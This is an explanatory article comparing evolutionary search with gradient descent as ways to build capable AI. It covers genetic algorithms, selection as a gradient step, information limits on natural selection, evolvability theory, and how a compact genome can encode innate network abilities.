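# Evolutionary and population-based search as a route to capable AI systems

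## Evolutionary search and gradient descent: the two procedures

Evolutionary search is any procedure that repeatedly varies candidate solutions, scores them and keeps or copies the better ones. Natural selection, the original case, produced animals that see, learn and plan without anyone designing them. Since the 1960s, engineers and computer scientists have used artificial versions to shape airfoils, draw up timetables and build neural networks. Today's large AI models get most of their abilities from a different procedure, gradient descent, which adjusts all of a network's parameters a little in the direction that most reduces a measured error. Both procedures accumulate small improvements, but gradient descent calculates which small change would help before making it, whereas evolutionary search has to try changes to find out which ones help.

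### The evolutionary loop

Someone first has to decide how to write a candidate down. A timetable, a wing or a neural network becomes a string of symbols or numbers, its genome, and the encoding is the rule that turns a genome back into the working thing. Eiben and Schoenauer, in *Evolutionary Computing*, a survey from 2005, describe a loop that nearly every variant follows from there:

1. **Initial population.** The program draws a set of genomes, usually at random and as evenly as it can across the possibilities.
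2. **Evaluation.** An evaluator, which may be a program, a test or a simulated environment, gives each candidate a score, its fitness. (In biology fitness means expected reproductive success; in an algorithm it is just this number.)
3. **Selection.** The program picks parents and favours the fitter ones. A common method is the tournament: draw a few candidates at random and take the best of them.
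4. **Variation.** Recombination, or crossover, builds offspring from pieces of two parents. Mutation makes small random changes to the result.
5. **Inheritance and replacement.** The offspring carry their parents' genomes apart from those changes. After evaluation, some or all of them take the places of older candidates, and the loop returns to selection.

Mutation makes changes without regard to whether they help, so selection directs the search. The fitness score is very often the only information the algorithm receives about the problem. Eiben and Schoenauer put fitness evaluation at 99% of the computation in most real problems, which is why researchers usually measure the computation used in a run by the number of evaluations.

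### Twenty bits by hand

This example uses 20-bit strings, and a string's fitness is its number of ones. The search starts from four random strings, A to D. The gap in each string marks where crossover will cut.

| | String | Ones | Part in this generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `01101001 011010010110` | 10 | survives |
| B | `11011011 100101101101` | 13 | parent, survives |
| C | `00100110 001101000011` | 8 | drops out |
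| D | `10110100 111011110010` | 12 | parent, survives |
| E | `11111011 111011110010` | 15 | offspring, survives |
| F | `10110100 000001101101` | 9 | offspring, drops out |

The four starting strings average 10.75 ones. Selection happens to pick the two best, B and D. Crossover joins the first eight bits of B to the last twelve of D to make E, which has 14 ones, more than either parent. The leftover pieces make F, which has 11. Mutation then flips each bit with a probability of 1 in 20, or about one flip per string. In E it turns the third bit from 0 to 1, raising the count to 15. F loses two ones. If the program now keeps the best four of the six strings, the survivors average 12.5. The program used only the counts throughout, not the fact that ones are good.

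Selecting the best from the parents and offspring combined guarantees that the top score never falls, but under other rules it can. Mitchell's *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* (1996) gives a similar example with four eight-bit strings, in which the offspring replace every parent. The average number of ones rises from 3 to 3.5, but the best string, which had six, is lost.

How long would it take to reach twenty ones? The simplest evolutionary algorithm allows an exact answer. It has one parent, makes one mutated copy at each step, flipping each of the *n* bits with probability 1/*n*, and keeps the copy if it scores at least as well. Suppose *s* bits are still wrong. The copy is certainly better if mutation flips one of those *s* bits and leaves everything else alone, which happens with probability

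$$s \cdot \frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{n-1}.$$

For 20 bits, this chance is about one in five when ten bits are wrong and one in 53 when a single bit is wrong. Adding the average waits from ten wrong bits down to none gives at most about 155 steps. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) uses this reasoning to prove that the average time grows at most in proportion to *n* log *n*. In *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm*, Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues (2014) derive a sharper formula, whose leading terms are *en* ln *n* − 1.89*n*. For 20 bits and a random start, the formula gives about 130 steps, compared with 1,048,576 possible strings.

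That saving depends on a score that rewards partial progress. Each correct bit adds a point whatever the other bits are, so some single flip always helps. Biologists and computer scientists picture this as a fitness landscape, a map on which each genome is a place, similar genomes lie close together, and height is fitness. Mitchell traces the idea to the biologist Sewall Wright in 1931. Counting ones makes a single smooth hill. A score that rewarded only the complete string of ones would make a flat plain with one spike, and selection would have nothing to act on until a copy landed on the spike by luck. Misleading landscapes are worse still. Hwang and colleagues point to artificial problems on which the one-parent algorithm needs on the order of *n* to the power *n* steps, while trying every string would take 2 to the power *n*.

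A population can also get stuck on a local peak, a genome better than all its neighbours but not the best there is. This is more likely once the candidates are nearly identical, because crossover between them produces little that is new, though the program still spends compute on every evaluation. Mitchell notes that in nature the fitness landscape also changes, since an organism's fitness depends on the others around it.

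### Gradient descent and backpropagation

A neural network is a long calculation. It multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple function and feeds the results into the next layer, which does the same. Training by gradient descent starts from random weights, runs the network on examples and measures how far the outputs fall from the desired ones. Calculus then supplies a slope for every weight: how fast the error would change if that weight rose slightly and the others stayed put. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. Each weight *w* takes a small step against its own slope,

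$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w},$$

where *E* is the error and *η*, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Then the cycle repeats with more examples.

Backpropagation computes the slopes by working backwards from the error. For example, a network might have two weights in a row, 2 and then 3. Given an input of 1, the first layer produces 1 × 2 = 2, and the output is 2 × 3 = 6. If the right answer is 5 and the error is the squared difference, the error is 1. The slope of the error with respect to the output is 2 × (6 − 5) = 2. The second weight multiplied a value of 2, so its slope is 2 × 2 = 4. That middle value was multiplied by 3, so the slope with respect to it is 2 × 3 = 6. The first weight multiplied an input of 1, so its slope is 6 × 1 = 6. One step with a learning rate of 0.01 changes the first weight to 1.94 and the second to 2.96, which lowers the output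 to 5.74 and the error to 0.55.

The calculation for the first weight reused a number already worked out for the later layer. Because of this reuse, one forward pass and one backward pass yield the slopes of all the weights, using a small multiple of the computation needed for the forward pass alone. That multiple hardly changes whether there are two weights or hundreds of billions. Measuring the slopes by nudging each weight separately would take one extra run per weight.

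Gradient descent requires the error to be differentiable, meaning that a tiny change in a weight must produce a correspondingly tiny, calculable change in the error. Language models meet this condition because the network outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the training error falls smoothly as the probability of the actual next token rises. Many other things one might want to optimize do not meet it. The share of exam questions a system gets right stays flat under most tiny changes to the weights and then jumps. Bit strings and program source code have no derivatives because a bit can only be 0 or 1, and a line of code can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount.

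Evolutionary search works in all these cases because it requires only a way to make a changed copy and score it. Gradient descent can handle some of them through reinforcement learning, which takes an arbitrary score, such as a win or a loss, and uses gradients to raise the probability of the outputs that scored well. The score doesn't have to be smooth, provided that the network producing the outputs is differentiable.

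Evolutionary search gets less information from each evaluation than gradient descent does. Backpropagation returns a slope for each weight, while an evaluator returns one number for the whole candidate. Turing (1950) described a similar limit for a machine taught only by reward and punishment, noting that the information it receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. Under suitable assumptions, selection across a population can still follow a gradient on average, but it has to estimate the slope from many scored copies. Eiben and Schoenauer, who work in the field, called it a mistake to compete with good numerical methods on problems with continuous parameters. They recommended evolution where those methods do not apply, or where they fail because the landscape has many peaks.

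### From the child machine to genetic programming

Turing's remark comes from the paper that proposed the imitation game, his test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. He thought programming an adult mind would take too much work, so he suggested programming a child's mind and educating it. The first child machine would probably be poor, so the experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because survival of the fittest is "a slow method for measuring advantages" and an experimenter who has traced the cause of a weakness can often think of a mutation to fix it.

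Working systems followed in the 1960s, from groups that worked largely independently. In the United States, Lawrence Fogel, with Owens and Walsh, developed *evolutionary programming*. Their candidates were finite-state machines, which move between a fixed set of states as inputs arrive, and they varied these machines only by randomly mutating the rules for changing state. In Germany, Ingo Rechenberg introduced *evolution strategies*, which Hans-Paul Schwefel developed further. These methods randomly perturb a list of real numbers, score the perturbed copies and move towards the better ones. Rechenberg used them on the shapes of devices such as airfoils, at first with one parent and one offspring.

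John Holland, at the University of Michigan, wanted to understand adaptation in nature more than to solve any particular problem. His *genetic algorithms* evolve a whole population, traditionally of bit strings, by selection, crossover and mutation, as in the 20-bit example. He presented a theory of them in his 1975 book. Around 1990, John Koza and others established *genetic programming*, in which the candidates are computer programs written as trees, and crossover swaps branches between two trees. By then the separate schools had begun to treat their methods as variants of one technology.

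Holland's followers had long thought crossover essential, while the evolution-strategy and evolutionary-programming schools did without it. By 2005, Eiben and Schoenauer could report general agreement that its value depends on the problem, and that it helps where swapping pieces between candidate solutions makes sense. Some theoretical results also favour it. For finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, Hwang and colleagues cite a bound of order *n*³ log *n* for an algorithm with crossover, compared with *n*⁴ for the one-parent algorithm without it.

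Two more families of methods combine evolution with neural networks. *Neuroevolution* evolves the networks themselves. In a basic version, the program tests 100 random sets of weights, keeps the best 20, and fills the other 80 places with mutated recombinations of them. The field now has a textbook by Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang, David Ha and Risto Miikkulainen. In a mailing-list notice titled *neuroevolution book*, Miikkulainen (2025) described it as the first of its kind. *Population-based training* is a hybrid in which many networks learn in parallel by gradient descent. Periodically, the program overwrites the weaker networks with copies of the stronger ones and slightly alters settings such as the learning rate.

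### What can evolve

Mitchell's book has separate sections on evolving programs, the weights of a fixed network, network architectures, and learning rules. Evolution's relationship to gradient descent is quite different across these uses.

Both procedures can optimize a network's weights, so the natural comparison is how much computation each needs to reach a given performance. When evolution searches for an architecture (the pattern of layers and connections) or a learning rule, scoring a candidate usually requires training a network with it. Gradient descent then runs as an inner loop within each training run, while evolution runs as an outer loop across many runs, replacing trial and error by human researchers. Programs, including the code of AI agents that act with tools over many steps, have no gradient with respect to their text. For these, the alternatives to evolution are human programmers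 or a language model that writes the code without any selection afterwards.

Success in one of these positions is weak evidence about the others. A method that discovers a good sorting program may not be able to train a language model from random weights, and a method that can't train one could still help improve the training procedure. There are therefore two questions about whether evolutionary search can produce capable AI. The first is whether it could do so working alone from simple beginnings, as natural selection did. The second is whether it adds something to a system in which gradient descent does most of the learning.

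## How natural selection compares with gradient descent as an optimiser

Natural selection is the only known case of evolutionary search producing intelligence on its own, so how well it optimizes is evidence about what an artificial version could do. Although selection doesn't calculate slopes, biologists can write the change it makes to a population in one generation as a slope multiplied by a step size, as in gradient descent. The match is exact only under assumptions that often don't hold in real populations.

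### Selection as a gradient step

The derivation starts from the Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970. Imagine a population of lizards of several types. Type *i* makes up a fraction *q*ᵢ of the population and has a trait value *θ*ᵢ, such as the length of its hind legs. Its relative fitness *w*ᵢ is its number of offspring divided by the population average, so *w* averages 1. The last ingredient, Δ*θ*ᵢ, is the difference between the offspring of type *i* and their parents. In one generation the average trait changes by

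$$\Delta\bar\theta = \mathrm{Cov}(w,\theta) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta\theta).$$

The covariance term is the effect of selection, and it is positive if lizards with longer legs leave more offspring. The other term is the average change between parent and offspring, weighted by fitness, which covers mutation and imperfect inheritance. Suppose half the lizards have 10 mm legs and a fitness of 0.9, and half have 12 mm legs and a fitness of 1.1. The covariance is 0.1, so selection raises the average from 11 mm to 11.1 mm. If all the offspring grew legs 0.05 mm shorter than their parents', half of that gain would disappear.

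The equation assumes nothing about biology. Frank (2025), in *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law of Algorithmic Learning*, calls it a notational description of change. It becomes more useful with several traits and a straight-line regression of fitness on all of them. The covariance term then turns into what biologists call the breeder's equation, or in this many-trait form the Lande equation:

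$$\Delta\bar{\boldsymbol\theta} = M\,\mathbf f.$$

*M* is the covariance matrix of the traits. Its diagonal holds the variance of each trait, and the other entries show how much each pair of traits varies together. The vector **f** is the selection gradient. Each of its entries is the change in relative fitness per unit increase in one trait while the others stay fixed. In real animals, only inherited differences pass to the next generation, so *M* has to be the covariance of the heritable part of the traits.

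Now give the lizards two traits, hind-leg length with a variance of 4 and foreleg length with a variance of 2, and let the two vary together with a covariance of 2. Each extra millimetre of hind leg raises relative fitness by 0.10, and each extra millimetre of foreleg lowers it by 0.05. The response is

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.10\\-0.05\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.3\\0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

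Forelegs get longer even though selection acts against long forelegs, because lizards with long hind legs tend to have long forelegs too. Plain gradient ascent would step along (0.10, −0.05), lengthening the hind legs and shortening the forelegs. Selection follows the same gradient, but the variation in the population changes the size and direction of the step.

Under some conditions, natural selection follows what machine learning calls the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes a probability distribution rather than by how far the parameters move. Shifting a trait's average by 1 mm is a small change if the animals differ by many millimetres and a large one if they are nearly identical. For normally distributed traits, the steepest step under this measure is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the traits' covariance matrix, which is the breeder's equation for how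 selection changes average traits. *Information-Geometric Optimization with Natural Selection* (Otwinowski, LaMont and Nourmohammad, 2020) derives this result for an infinite population with normally distributed traits, no mutation and no random loss of variants.

They also find a link with Newton's method, which uses the curvature of a hill as well as its slope to jump towards the top. On a hill with constant curvature *C*, a population that starts with mean *μ*₀ and covariance Σ₀ moves in time *t* by

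$$\mu_t-\mu_0=\left(\tfrac{1}{t}\,\Sigma_0^{-1}+C\right)^{-1}\nabla f,$$

where ∇*f* is the slope at the start. Early on, the population's own variation sets the step. Later the curvature takes over, as in Newton's method. With one trait, a variance of 4, a slope of 0.1 and a curvature of 0.01, the summit lies 10 units away. After 100 units of time the mean has moved 8 units and the variance has shrunk to 0.8. But 8 units is four of the original standard deviations, and only about one individual in 30,000 lies that far out. A population of a few hundred would have run out of variants long before. Selection only changes the proportions of variants that already exist, so mutation and recombination have to keep supplying new ones.

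Frank extends the comparison to most of the algorithms that train neural networks. He writes a step of any of them as

$$\Delta\theta = M\mathbf f + \mathbf b + \boldsymbol\xi,$$

with a force **f** (usually the slope of performance), a metric *M* that rescales it, a bias **b** such as momentum from earlier steps, and random noise **ξ**. Natural selection takes *M* from the covariance of traits. Newton's method calculates it from the curvature at a single point. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, estimates part of it from the gradients it has met along the way and adds momentum. For an algorithm that updates one set of weights instead of a population, Frank lets the variation shrink towards zero, so that the regression slopes become ordinary gradients. He presents the law as a mathematical structure, not as an empirical hypothesis. It sorts algorithms by where each term comes from, but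 it leaves out what the terms cost to obtain, and that is where evolution and backpropagation differ most.

A closer match exists for one very simple evolutionary algorithm. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a procedure that keeps a single neural network and adds a small random number, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, to every weight. If the error *U* falls, the procedure accepts the mutation. If the error rises by Δ*U*, it accepts with probability *e* to the power −*β*Δ*U*, so a larger *β* makes it stricter. As the mutations become very small, the weights *x* follow

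$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla U + \text{noise}.$$

Sideways movements are equally likely in either direction, so they cancel over many independent runs. The average movement follows gradient descent with a learning rate of *βσ*²/2. If the procedure rejects every harmful mutation, the average movement still points straight downhill, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

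This result involves no population or crossover, and Whitelam and colleagues say that more complicated evolutionary schemes do not correspond to simple gradient descent. They compare their proof to the theorems showing that a large enough network can represent any smooth function, which don't show how to find the right network. The equivalence also holds only on average. In any one run with a million weights, the random movement in each step is much larger than the downhill progress, so moving in the same average direction doesn't mean the two methods need the same amount of computation.

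### How much a population learns in a generation

An animal's whole life gives natural selection one number, its count of offspring, which does not show which genes were responsible. Information theory can measure, in bits, how much information a population can gain from these counts. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

Suppose animals reproduce asexually, each leaves two offspring, and selection removes the worse half. Keeping half the candidates yields at most one bit of information per generation. A variant carried by one animal in 1,000 would need about ten generations to take over, since halving the competition ten times reduces it about a thousandfold. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed that the number of deaths needed to spread a variant through a population doesn't depend on how strongly selection favours it. Weaker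 selection spreads the same deaths over more generations. Motoo Kimura then equated this number of deaths with the information gained. According to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011), the relation applies very generally to asexual populations but fails once organisms recombine their genes.

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay calculated how much difference recombination makes. In his model, a genome has *G* bits and its fitness is the sum of each bit's separate contribution, much as in the 20-bit example. The whole population gains up to roughly one bit per generation with mutation alone, but can gain on the order of √*G* bits per generation with recombination.

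Shuffling genes lets selection keep making large gains because it keeps the population varied. If each offspring draws all *G* bits of its genome from a well-mixed gene pool in which half the bits are right, the number of right bits varies between offspring with a standard deviation of √*G*/2. Keeping the better half raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or about 400 bits in one generation for a genome of a million bits. The next round of shuffling restores most of the variation. An asexual population that starts out equally varied can make the same gain once, but after that its members are copies of a few winners, and mutation adds little useful variety.

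MacKay's result depends on each bit contributing separately. Where a gene helps only alongside certain others, recombination breaks up good combinations as well as making new ones, and the advantage can disappear. An earlier limit by Worden, which allows for sexual reproduction, is far lower, at around one bit per generation for mammals. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* recounts how Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, combined this limit with a mutation rate of one error per hundred million DNA bases per generation. He concluded that selection could maintain at most a hundred million meaningful bases in a mammal's genome, or 25 megabytes. A higher rate of information gain would raise that ceiling, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how genes combine.

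Gradient descent doesn't fit neatly on the same scale, but the most information it can get from text is easy to calculate. Each token, drawn from 100,000 possibilities, provides at most about 17 bits, so a page of a thousand tokens provides at most about 17,000. A trained model gets much less because it already predicts most of the tokens well. Backpropagation may turn the page into billions of slopes, but they can't contain more information about the language than the page does. Even with these limits, a network can learn far more from one page than an asexual population can from one generation.

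Learning also slows as a population becomes uniform. In *information geometry 16*, John Baez restates a theorem by the statistician R. A. Fisher to show that the square of the rate at which a population learns equals the variance of its fitness. A population of identical animals therefore learns nothing, however harsh the selection.

### Blind mutation, drift and moving targets

Random mutation does more harm on average as the number of traits grows. When a population is on a narrow ridge in the fitness landscape, a few directions lead along the crest and all the others lead down. Otwinowski and colleagues calculate that the expected loss of fitness from a random mutation grows in proportion to the number of harmful directions. Recombination does better when genes contribute independently to fitness, because offspring then vary in the same directions as their parents and stay on the ridge.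 MacKay's result is also limited to genes that contribute independently, and Otwinowski and colleagues note that most fitness landscapes do not meet this condition.

Good mutations also often vanish through genetic drift, the random change in a population's make-up that occurs because some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others. In a standard model with rare mutations, a new variant with a 1% fitness advantage has a 99% chance of dying out, so the same improvement would have to arise about a hundred times, on average, to spread once. Gradient descent is also noisy, because of its training batches, but it computes a slope for every weight at every step, so a small improvement doesn't depend on a single copy surviving by chance. Drift can help on rugged landscapes, where a population may need to move off a minor peak before it can find a higher one.

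A species' fitness landscape also shifts as other species adapt. Leong, Imaizumi and colleagues (2025), in *Implications From the Analogous Relationship Between Evolutionary and Learning Processes*, give the example of butterflies whose wings look like leaves. Any improvement in the eyesight of the birds that hunt them changes which wing patterns work. The paper compares this contest to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Each network changes the other's error surface as it trains. The surface that gradient descent follows can therefore shift too, though it does not in ordinary language-model training on a fixed body of text.

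### What evolution cannot learn quickly

In 2007 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a model of which behaviours evolution could acquire in a reasonable time. An organism is a function that gives a yes-or-no response, written as +1 or −1, to each condition it might meet. An ideal function gives the best response to every condition. Performance is the average product of the organism's response and the ideal one, so a perfect organism scores 1 and one that responds at random scores 0 on average. At each step the model generates a limited number of mutants. If some outperform the current organism by more than a set tolerance, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, a mutant with about the same performance replaces it. A class of functions is evolvable if this process gets close to any ideal function in the class within a polynomial number of steps, meaning a number that grows no faster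 than a fixed power of the number of inputs.

Feldman (2018), in *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions*, describes his earlier proof that evolvability is, within polynomial limits, equivalent to learning from correlational statistical queries. Such a learner can query how well any function it chooses agrees with the right answers on average, but it never sees an individual case together with its answer. This restriction is severe, as the parity functions show.

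A parity function has a hidden subset of *n* switches and answers yes when an odd number of them are on. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all switch settings. A guess that classifies 19 of 20 switches correctly therefore does no better than chance, the same as a guess with none correct, so selection cannot favour guesses that are closer to the right subset. *Weak Evolvability Equals Strong Evolvability* (Yu and Zhou, 2009) reports Valiant's result that parity functions are not evolvable under any representation. A learner that sees individual cases can treat each one as an equation and usually solve a 20-switch problem after little more than 20 cases. Gradient descent on large batches of examples has much the same trouble with parity as evolution, since it also works from averages. In theory, then, the two procedures differ less from each other than either does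 from exact reasoning about single cases.

Evolution can also fail on simpler rules, such as the conjunction "eat it if it is red and soft and sweet". Feldman proved that conjunctions are not evolvable under yes-or-no scoring if evolution has to succeed whatever mixture of conditions the environment presents. (Yu and Zhou had claimed the opposite.) His proof constructs environments in which partly correct rules get no partial credit. If responses can instead take intermediate values and the penalty is the squared distance from the right answer, conjunctions become evolvable in every environment. Linear threshold functions add up weighted inputs and respond if the total is high enough, as a simple artificial neuron does. They also become evolvable in every environment under this scoring, provided that cases do not fall too close to the threshold. To evolve them, mutation only needs to add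 a small multiple of one input at a time, and performance never has to drop. Feldman thinks graded scoring is realistic for many biological functions because most genes can vary continuously in how much protein they produce.

These worst-case theorems show that no evolutionary process of Valiant's kind can learn every member of a class. They leave open whether animals ever needed to learn the hard members.

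A landscape can also be difficult to search when every step raises fitness. When mutations are rare and selection is strong, a population has one genotype at a time and moves along paths on which fitness never falls. *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps* calls these accessible paths. They can end at a local peak that is not the highest. *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit* argues that this will probably happen on complex landscapes, because the mathematical models studied so far have many more local peaks than global ones.

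A population may never reach even a minor peak. Artem Kaznatcheev argued in 2019 that some landscapes have uphill paths whose length grows exponentially with the number of genes. Such a path resembles a ridge that winds through a large share of all possible genotypes, rising slightly at every mutation. A population on it could keep adapting for as long as the species existed without reaching the top. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues showed in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014) that on many landscapes, the time a population takes to find a gene sequence with a new function grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, even where broad slopes of rising fitness exist. By contrast, counting ones took only about *n* log *n* steps because every string had a short path to the top.

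People sometimes cite the no-free-lunch theorem, published by David Wolpert and William Macready in 1997, as a further limit. It states that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to candidates, leaving aside repeated visits to the same candidate. If every assignment of scores to the million or so 20-bit strings were equally likely, scoring a thousand of them would reveal nothing about the rest, and a near copy of the best string so far would be no more likely to score well than a string picked at random. But real problems are not a random sample of these assignments, almost all of which are noise. A slightly altered wing, for example, usually flies about as well as the original. The theorem implies that both evolution and gradient descent need some regularity of this kind to work, but it allows one to outperform the other on a particular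 task, and evolution to beat blind guessing.

### How selection can improve its own variation

Most of these limits take the supply of mutations as given. But animals inherit a developmental system that turns changes in genes into changes in bodies, and that system evolves too. If it evolves to produce useful variants more often, fewer later mutations will be wasted, even though they are still random at the level of DNA. The biologists Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry made this argument in the essay *How can evolution learn?*, which Leong and colleagues cite as a recent landmark in the debate. One obvious difficulty is that selection can't favour a developmental system for benefits that will arrive only in the future.

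Kounios, Clune and colleagues (2016) answer in *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory* that machine learning faces the same difficulty and overcomes it whenever a model generalizes from past examples to new ones. They simulated organisms with 100 genes and 100 traits on a landscape with many peaks, where the value of each trait depends on the others present. In one version, each gene controlled exactly one trait. Evolution started from random genotypes 1,000 times and got stuck on a lower peak every time. In the other, genes influenced one another's traits through a network of regulatory connections that had itself evolved under selection. With a highly evolved network, all 1,000 runs reached one of the two highest peaks.

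The network works like an associative memory. Selection strengthens connections between traits that appear together in successful organisms, following the same mathematics as a simple learning rule for neural networks. These connections are useful immediately because they help build a body that is already good. They also bias later mutations towards combinations that resemble past successes. Ordinary peaks are easy to find, and in this landscape they share features with the rare high peaks, so a network shaped by ordinary peaks helps to find the high ones.

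This works only if the peaks have something in common, as Kounios and colleagues say. They expect peaks to share features wherever fitness is a sum of effects that each involve only a few traits. The 1,000 successes also don't include the selection needed to evolve the network beforehand.

The mutation rate is a case where immediate and long-term benefits conflict. On rugged landscapes, a higher rate would help a population leave minor peaks, but most of the extra mutations are immediately harmful. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* reports that selection on such landscapes typically drives the rate below what long-term adaptation needs. Engineers ran into the same problem when they let evolutionary algorithms adjust their own mutation rates. This worked on toy problems, but on more complex ones the rates generally evolved to suboptimal levels. So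 selection can improve its own variation as a side effect of improving current organisms, but it cannot favour a change that harms them now and helps only later.

### Whether evolution optimizes anything

A more basic objection is that evolution has no objective, since nothing in nature calculates fitness. Cohen and Marron (2023), in *Evolution is driven by natural autoencoding*, describe evolution as the persistence of interactions that can repeat themselves, with no designated goals, loss function or optimization. They see sexual reproduction as a particular problem for the optimizing view because it breaks up an animal's genome, however fit the animal is, and none of its offspring inherits the same combination of genes.

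Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2022) take the opposite position in *Toward a theory of evolution as multilevel learning*. The first principle of their theory is that every evolving system has a loss function, which evolution minimizes. Because they assume this, the theory can show what would follow from it but is not evidence for it.

The argument from sex is the weaker part of Cohen and Marron's case. Sex breaks up genomes, which prevents selection from optimizing them individually, but selection can still change how common each gene is, and in MacKay's model the shuffling makes this much faster. Their point about goals is harder to dismiss. In the Price equation, fitness is only an after-the-fact count of descendants. If each type's fitness is constant, average fitness rises, and selection behaves like an optimizer of that average. But if a type's fitness depends on which other types are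 present, there may be no quantity that keeps rising.

Natural selection does not always climb a fixed fitness landscape. Among male side-blotched lizards in California, orange-throated males take territory from blue-throated ones, blue-throated males guard their mates well enough to keep out yellow-throated ones, and yellow-throated males sneak into the territories of orange-throated ones. Each type spreads when the one it beats is common, so each becomes common in turn. The Price equation correctly describes every generation, and every step follows the current selection gradient. But after a few years the population is roughly back where it started, which could not happen if each step took it higher on one fixed landscape.

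An evolutionary algorithm with a fixed evaluator avoids this objection, because an engineer has written the objective down. The fixed objective also makes the algorithm less like natural selection, which produced intelligent animals without anything scoring them for intelligence. Competitors, prey and parasites kept changing which traits helped animals survive and reproduce, and a fixed score leaves out those changing pressures.

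## How a genome can carry innate abilities and speed up learning

Animals pass on their genes, not the connections in their brains, so whatever natural selection achieves has to fit into the genome. Yet many animals can do difficult things soon after birth with almost no practice, such as building a web (spiders) or swimming (whales). Their genomes must hold much of what their brains need to do these things, but a genome's size limits how much it can hold.

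### The arithmetic of the genomic bottleneck

DNA has four bases, so each position in a genome carries at most two bits. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, begin with the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose genome of about 10⁸ bases could store up to 2 × 10⁸ bits. A full table of the connections between the worm's 302 neurons has 302 × 302 entries, or about 90,000, so the genome could hold that table many times over.

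The human genome is too small to list every connection in the cortex. Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that the genome holds roughly 10⁹ bits and that the cortex has about 10¹⁰ neurons. (The usual count of three billion bases gives 6 × 10⁹ bits, which doesn't change the argument.) Identifying one neuron among 10¹⁰ takes about 33 bits, so if each neuron connects to 3,000 others, listing its targets takes about 100,000 bits, and the list for the whole cortex takes about 10¹⁵. Shuvaev and colleagues give the same figure as a minimum and conclude that the list would need 100,000 to a million times more information than the genome can hold. They call this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. The real gap is wider because only part of the genome concerns the brain.

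The genome must therefore hold rules for how neurons connect and how experience later adjusts the connections. Such rules can be very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. Growing nerve fibres find their destinations using molecules on the surfaces of other cells, and much of the cortex repeats similar columns of cells, so one description can cover many columns. But simple rules produce regular, repetitive structures, and Shuvaev and colleagues doubt that these can encode anything as specific as web-building or a rat's inborn fear of the smell of foxes. Even one such ability needs an explanation, however much of animal behaviour is innate.

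### Growing a large network from a small one

Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a short description can produce a network that is good at a particular task. They used two artificial neural networks, a larger one that performs the task and stands for the brain, and a smaller "genomic" network that stands for the genome and only produces the larger one's weights. Every neuron in the large network has a binary label, representing the molecular tags on a real neuron. Given the labels of two neurons, the genomic network outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair builds the large network.

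The labels make the saving possible because each added binary digit doubles the number of neurons they can tell apart. Ten digits are enough for 1,024 neurons, and 34 would be enough for 10¹⁰. The smallest possible genomic network therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons.

Training repeats three steps, 500 times in the image experiments:

1. Gradient descent trains the large network briefly on its task.
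2. Gradient descent trains the genomic network to reproduce the resulting weights from the labels. It is too small to memorize them, so it produces an approximation.
3. The approximate weights replace those of the large network, and the loop returns to the first step.

Over many rounds, the large network reaches weights that work well and have a short description. Shuvaev and colleagues then measured the generated network's performance before any further training. With random weights, it would be right 10% of the time on either image task below.

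| Task | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Small colour photographs | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

In the first row, 1,973 numbers replace 636,010. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights among the connections, accuracy fell back to 10%, so the genomic network had encoded where each weight belongs, not just the right mix of strong and weak weights. On the video game *BeamRider*, performance before training stayed excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression.

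These ratios are far below the 100,000 or more that a human brain would need. The logarithm is a reason to expect higher ratios in larger networks, but it sets only a minimum size, and no experiment came near the scale of a brain. The researchers also fixed the layout of each large network by hand. The photograph classifier, for example, was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image. That layout is useful prior knowledge that the compression figures don't include.

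A compressed description might also keep what is general about a task and drop the accidental details, but the results on this were mixed. A genomic network trained on digits made learning on pictures of clothing slightly slower than starting from random weights. One trained on the colour photographs cut training on photographs of house numbers from about 20 epochs (passes through the training data) to one. Copying every trained weight cut it by as much, but transferred 92 times as many numbers. Generating only the first layer worked better than copying it, reaching 50% accuracy in 3.2 epochs instead of 4.8. Early layers tend to respond to simple features that many images share. Generating only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch.

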